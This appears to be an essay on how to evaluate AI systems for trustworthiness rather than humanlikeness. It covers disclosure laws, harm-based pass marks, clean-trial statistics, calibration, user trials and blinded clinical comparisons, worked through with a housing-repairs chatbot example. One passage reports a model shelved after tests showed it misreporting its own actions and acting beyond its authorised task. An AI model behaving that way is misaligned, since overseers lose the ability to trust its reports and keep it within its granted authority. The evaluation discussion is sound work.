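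*Told to act like a shy young internet user, GPT-4.5 fooled judges in 73% of five-minute chats*

The first paragraph could then add that the model scored 36 per cent without the persona, and that the study did not test whether its answers were correct.

Researchers can make mistakes in their own publicity too. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) announced their warmth study by saying that warm chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate", but the paper reports error rates up to 30 percentage points higher. A model that falls from 80 right answers in 100 to 50 has lost 30 points and is 37.5 per cent less accurate. On plain questions, error rates rose by an average of 7.4 points, so "up to 30%" gives readers a poor idea of the usual effect.

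### Laws that require disclosure

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI. The exception is where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Under the Act's timetable, the duty began on 2 August 2026.

A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A second California law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 to companion chatbots, which people use for social contact. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must give a clear notice that it isn't. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be children that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

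China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft regulators published in December 2025 would have required providers to tell users they were talking to a machine and to remind them after two hours of continuous use.

A Turing-style test could help to apply these laws. If judges who know that a machine may be present still can't pick it out, it isn't obvious that it's a machine, and an ordinary user with no warning is even more likely to be misled. A low pass mark is the cautious choice here, because an unnecessary notice does little harm. The notice would make the machine fail any Turing-style test, so a product that complies with the law differs from the system that passed.

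### Whether disclosure reduces overtrust

If people mistake a machine for a person, telling them what it is corrects that mistake but doesn't show them which of its answers are wrong. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants accepted most of the wrong answers even though they knew the answers came from a machine.

In Shekar and colleagues' experiment with random labels, the label "AI" instead of "Doctor" detectably lowered trust only in the machine's better answers. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a notice that advice comes from AI could lead people to reject more good advice without protecting them from bad advice. But the experiment compared the AI label with a doctor's authority rather than with no label, so a plain notice could have a different effect.

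Disclosure is more useful against deception about who is speaking. Someone who believes a companion chatbot is a lonely widower may send it money, and a clear notice could prevent that. A criminal would leave the notice out, so the law helps mainly with companies that intend to obey it. For someone who already knows the adviser is a machine, a more useful notice would give the machine's error rate on the kind of question they are asking.

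## Testing separately whether a system merits trust

Evaluators have to measure how often a machine is wrong before anyone can tell its users, and they can do this without asking whether it seems human. They first specify the task and the users, list the failures that matter, and set a tolerable rate for each based on the harm it causes. They then test the system against those rates and keep checking it once people are using it.

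### From harm to a pass mark

Suppose a housing association wants a chatbot to take repair requests. It gets 20,000 requests a year, about 400 of them emergencies such as a smell of gas. Tenants write on their phones, some in a second language and some in a panic, so a test using neat sentences typed by office staff would be too easy. The association draws up this list (all its figures are invented).

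| Failure | What it tests | Harm | Highest tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats an emergency as routine | Accuracy | Injury or a flooded flat | 0.1% of emergencies |
| Sends an emergency plumber to a dripping tap | Accuracy | A wasted £90 | 5% of routine requests |
| Is wrong after saying it is sure | Calibration: whether stated confidence matches how often it is right | The tenant doesn't check | 5% of answers given as sure |
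| Changes its verdict when the tenant rewords the request | Consistency | Help depends on how people write | 2% of reworded requests |
| Invents a repair rule | Honesty about limits | A tenant pays a bill the landlord owes | 1% of questions it can't answer |
| Orders work above its spending limit | Staying within granted authority | An unapproved bill | None, because other software must block it |

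The mark for missed emergencies comes from a short calculation:

highest tolerable failure rate = serious harms tolerated per year / (occasions per year × chance that a failure causes serious harm).

After talking to tenants, the association decides to tolerate one serious harm in ten years, or 0.1 a year. It thinks a quarter of missed emergencies would cause serious harm, since most tenants would phone when nobody came. The highest tolerable rate of missed emergencies is then 0.1 / (400 × 0.25) = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. A needless call-out costs only £90, so the association accepts a 5 per cent rate of those, the rate its phone staff manage now.

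The association should also find out how many emergencies its phone staff miss. If they miss 1 per cent, rejecting a chatbot that misses 0.5 per cent would leave tenants worse off, even though the chatbot is over the 0.1 per cent mark. The association could adopt the chatbot and keep 0.1 per cent as a target, as long as it tells tenants that the chatbot hasn't met it.

### What a run of clean trials proves

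A system that never fails in testing may still fail later. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, because a system with any higher rate would have a clean run less than one time in 20. For small p, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

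p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

So 300 clean trials support the claim "under 1 per cent", and 3,000 support "under 0.1 per cent".

A trial counts only if the failure could have happened in it. A random sample of 300 repair requests would contain about six emergencies, and a system that recognised all six could still miss up to 39 per cent of emergencies overall. This is the exact figure, because the 3/n approximation is too rough for only six trials.

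To support its 0.1 per cent mark, the association needs 3,000 emergency requests, which is seven and a half years' worth. Staff could write variations on old requests, but 3,000 variations on the same 50 messages would be much weaker evidence than 3,000 separate requests.

It would do better to rely less on the chatbot. A simple filter could send any message that mentions gas, smoke or sparks straight to a person. If the filter misses at most 5 per cent of emergencies, and the chatbot misses at most 2 per cent of those that get past the filter, together they miss at most 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1 per cent. Sixty trials without a miss would support the first figure and 150 would support the second, though confidence in the combined result is a little lower. The 150 trials have to use emergencies that the filter missed, because those are likely to be oddly worded.

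A test that allows no failures can reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half of a 1 per cent limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A larger test can allow a few failures and still support the claim that the failure rate is under 1 per cent.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to support "under 1 per cent" |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 |
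| 1 | about 475 |
| 2 | about 630 |
| 3 | about 775 |

With 775 trials and three failures allowed, the same system would pass about 46 per cent of the time. The evaluator has to choose the row before starting, as with the size of a Turing-style test.

A medical trial shows how many questions a clean safety record can leave unanswered. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, an experimental Google system that interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses. At a clinic in Boston, 100 patients used it up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched every chat, with instructions to stop it if, for example, the patient became very distressed or the advice might cause harm, but no chat had to be stopped.

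By the 3/n rule, the true rate of such stops could be as high as 3 per cent. The researchers also switched to a faster underlying model after 50 chats because replies had become slow. Each version therefore had only about 50 clean chats, so its true rate could be nearly 6 per cent.

Counting only stops as failures is also a narrow measure. The supervising doctors spoke up on three other occasions, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation. If those count as failures, the failure rate was 3 per cent, with an upper bound of nearly 8 per cent. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so these figures don't apply to those groups.

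### Accuracy, calibration and consistency

An accuracy figure depends on what counts as right. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the one doctors eventually settled on for 90 per cent of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. That diagnosis was in the top three for 75 per cent of them and at the top for only 56 per cent. The first figure may be the one that matters to a doctor, who can work through a list of seven, but a patient who reads only the top diagnosis would see the right one just over half the time.

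Calibration lets users judge which answers they can leave unchecked. Suppose the housing association asks its chatbot 200 questions about repair rules and has it state its confidence in each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 83 | 83% | 12 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives more weight to rows with more answers:

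(40/200) × 5 + (60/200) × 10 + (100/200) × 12 = 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 points.

The average can hide poor results in the row that matters most. Tenants will probably act without checking when the chatbot gives an answer with 95 per cent confidence, and 17 of those 100 answers were wrong. The association's limit was 5, so the chatbot fails, and the excess is too large to be explained by chance. If the chatbot says "definitely" and "I think" instead of giving percentages, the evaluator can count how often it is right after each phrase.

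The evaluator should also measure how often right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, because a low calibration error isn't enough on its own. The chatbot got 151 of the 200 questions right, or 75.5 per cent. If it had claimed 75.5 per cent confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but tenants couldn't have used its confidence to tell which answers to check.

To test consistency, the evaluator repeats a question and rewords it. "Water coming through the ceiling" and "celing dripping bad, lights flickring" should get the same response. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research in health care, lists variation between responses as one reason models give patients inconsistent information.

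Two systems can both be right 90 per cent of the time and still need different safeguards. Suppose one always fails on the same tenth of questions, perhaps those about shared boilers. The association can send those questions to a person. If the other fails at random, it has only a 59 per cent chance (0.9^5) of answering the same question correctly five times running. Asking it the question several times and comparing the answers might reveal its errors, but a list of forbidden topics would not help.

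### Honesty about limits and staying within authority

An evaluator can test whether a chatbot admits what it doesn't know by asking questions that have no answer. If a tenancy agreement has 12 clauses, the evaluator might ask for the rule on damp in clause 14 and count how often the chatbot makes one up. They should also count how often it says it doesn't know when it could have answered, since a chatbot that always declined would never make up a rule.

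If a system can act as well as talk, the evaluator should compare its account of its actions with a log of them, and check whether it had permission to take them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, on these grounds in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model didn't always disclose its actions accurately in tests, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

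Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. None of the reported reasons concerned how well the model converses. Neither report gives a failure rate or the rate OpenAI would have accepted, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

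### Testing the system with its users

People using a system can reach the wrong answer even when the system can give the right one on its own. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, such as looking after themselves or calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all since superseded, and the rest used any source they liked.

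| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than those who used their own sources. If a regulator had required 90 per cent accuracy in naming conditions, the models would have passed when tested alone but failed badly when tested with users. Bean and colleagues found that people often left out important details and sometimes didn't use a correct suggestion from the model. Tests with simulated patients didn't predict these failures.

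The participants were reading about an illness rather than suffering from it. Real patients might do better, because a person with a headache can say whether it came on suddenly even if a written scenario doesn't mention it. They might also do worse, because they are frightened or in pain. A newer system that asks for missing details, as AMIE does, could also narrow the gap. These are reasons to repeat the trial with current systems and real patients, but not to return to testing the model alone.

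The housing association should therefore test its chatbot with tenants. It could randomly assign some to the chatbot and others to the phone line, give them all the same repair problems, and compare how many get the right help. To measure overtrust, it should also include some wrong answers and count how many of these tenants accept. If tenants do no better with the chatbot than by phone, its accuracy in office tests is no reason to switch, though it might still be cheaper.

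### Blinded comparison with professionals

Some researchers have kept the hidden witnesses of a Turing-style test but ask which did the job better instead of which is human. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared an earlier version of AMIE with 20 primary care doctors. Actors played 159 patients from written cases. Each patient had two typed consultations of up to 20 minutes, one with a doctor and one with AMIE, in random order. Neither was allowed to reveal whether it was human.

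Three specialists then rated both consultations for each patient without knowing which was AMIE's. They rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate. When the researchers had AMIE make diagnoses from the doctors' conversations, it did about as well as it had with its own. The doctors had therefore gathered much the same information, and AMIE's advantage seems to have come from interpreting it.

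Blinding stops raters from scoring an answer higher or lower because a machine wrote it. Physicians in the study by Shekar and colleagues, for example, seemed to rate machine answers lower when they knew the source. Unlike the interrogators in a Turing-style test, the specialists also had the correct diagnosis in front of them, so they could recognize a wrong answer however fluent it was.

A smooth manner could still affect ratings of empathy and communication, which made up most of the measures. AMIE's replies were significantly longer and more structured than the doctors'. Tu and colleagues suggest this may have made it seem that more time went into them. Typed consultations were also unfamiliar to the doctors, who might have done better by phone or video. Nearly all the patients had a disease, whereas much of a primary care doctor's work is ruling disease out.

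Researchers can reduce the effect of style and then check whether raters can still tell the machine's work from a person's. After the Boston trial, Brodeur and colleagues cut AMIE's and the doctors' lists of diagnoses to the same length and put both sets of treatment plans into a standard format. Raters then guessed the source correctly 59 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of 49 to 69. They could have got that score by chance, but some may have recognised AMIE's work.

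The raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. As with a Turing-style test, failing to find a difference in safety doesn't prove there is none. The doctors' assessments also weren't independent of AMIE's, because the doctors saw the patients after AMIE had, and in 44 of the 60 cases where they completed a survey, they had been able to read its transcript or summary first.

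Blinding also can't show what happens to patients afterwards. Every patient in the Boston trial used AMIE, so there was no comparison group to show whether it improved their care. Their attitudes towards AI became more positive after the chat, but this doesn't show that the system deserved their trust. In everyday use, patients will usually know they are dealing with a machine, and they may respond differently to the same advice. An evaluator therefore needs a blinded test to compare the quality of the work and an unblinded one to see how people act on it.

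A single consultation is also a short test. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) describes a longer version of the blinded format, in which actors made three visits about two days apart. New information emerged at each visit, so AMIE and the doctors had to revise their plans.

### The moral Turing test

Moral questions have no agreed answer key, so raters can't check a machine's answers as they can check a medical diagnosis. In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen and his colleagues proposed a moral Turing test, which a machine passes if judges can't tell its moral discourse from a person's. They saw that a machine could fail by sounding better than a person, so they also proposed a comparative version, in which judges say which answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

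Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions with GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. They asked 68 undergraduates to explain why ten acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or weren't wrong. They chose the best student answer for each act and paired it with GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults compared the two answers in each pair without knowing that a machine had written any of them.

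The adults rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, fair, intelligent, rational and trustworthy than the human answers, and found no clear difference in compassion. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative version. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, people picked it out 58 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the act, so GPT-4 failed the original version. Many said they had recognised the computer's answer by its word choice and length. GPT-4's answers were somewhat longer, and the researchers had not told it to sound like a student.

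Passing the comparative version is far from enough to show that a machine deserves moral trust. The judges called the writer of a short paragraph trustworthy without seeing how that writer behaved. Explaining why theft is wrong is easier than refusing to help with a theft when a user offers a good excuse. The human competitors were students asked for a few sentences, not people experienced in giving moral advice. Aharoni and colleagues warn, based on their result, that people may uncritically accept harmful moral guidance because it reads so well.

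Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to using imitation as the standard at all. A machine could imitate good moral talk while reasoning badly or deceiving the judges. They would rather verify a system that has a transparent design and explicitly represents the norms behind its decisions. An inspector could then look up the rule that produced a decision instead of guessing from the machine's explanation.

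That is a better standard where engineers can meet it, but a language model doesn't store its norms as a list that an inspector can read. Engineers can still verify the ordinary software around the model. For example, an inspector can read the code that enforces the housing association's spending limit by blocking orders above, say, £500, and confirm that the chatbot can't bypass it. The association still has to test behaviour for decisions that no such code controls, such as how to answer a tenant who asks for help evicting a lodger.

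The test also has defenders, including the philosopher Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*. Proudfoot compared it with Turing's own test in 2024, and Bohn published a further reply in 2025. Even if the test does reveal moral competence, an evaluator would still need to check conduct separately, because a competent agent can behave badly.

### Asking what the system is for

In August 2026, José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues published an alternative to imitation in *Science*, called "The next Turing tests". CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge AI research centre, sets out their argument. Researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, but its focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes discussions of artificial general intelligence. The article proposes judging systems from three standpoints instead:

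- Diversity: whether a system has the right mix of abilities, behaviours, strengths and weaknesses for a particular role.
- Partnership: whether working with it makes people more capable over time, or leaves them dependent and less skilled.
- Systemicity: whether using it is good for society as a whole, including people who never use it.

Diversity fits with starting from a task. A repairs chatbot may be ideal even if it can't write a sonnet, and being able to pass for a plumber doesn't make it any better. Assessing partnership requires more than the Oxford trial measured. Housing staff who stop taking repair calls may lose the ability to recognise a gas leak from a vague description, and then nobody will notice when the chatbot misses one. A one-day test can't detect this loss of skill, so the association would have to retest its staff after, say, six months and a year.

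Systemicity is the hardest to turn into a pass mark. If the chatbot saves money and the association closes its phone line, tenants without smartphones lose out, even if every chatbot conversation is excellent. Evaluators can measure how long those tenants wait for repairs, but someone still has to decide how much delay is acceptable in return for a faster service for everyone else. Hernández-Orallo lists among his recent work PREP-Eval, a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance. Registering the acceptable delay beforehand would help, because an organisation that has already saved the money will be tempted to accept whatever delay it finds.

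### Watching the system in use

Real users will send messages that no tester thought of, and the supplier may change the model. The association should therefore have staff check a random sample of conversations every month, and decide in advance how many failures will trigger action.

Suppose the association's limit for some failure is 1 per cent and staff check 500 relevant conversations a month. A system exactly at the limit would fail in five of them on average, and in ten or more in about 3 per cent of months. Ten failures a month is therefore a reasonable trigger, with few false alarms. But if the failure rate doubled to 2 per cent, the system would reach that trigger in only about 54 per cent of months, so the association should also watch for several bad months in a row.

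If the chatbot misses even one gas leak, all urgent requests should go to a person until staff know what went wrong, without waiting for a monthly count of missed emergencies. Random checks would rarely find such a case among 20,000 requests, so tenants need an easy way to report one, and staff should compare the chatbot's decisions with what plumbers find when they arrive.

When the supplier changes the model, the old trials no longer support the old claim. The association should rerun all its tests before tenants use the new version, including those the old version passed easily.
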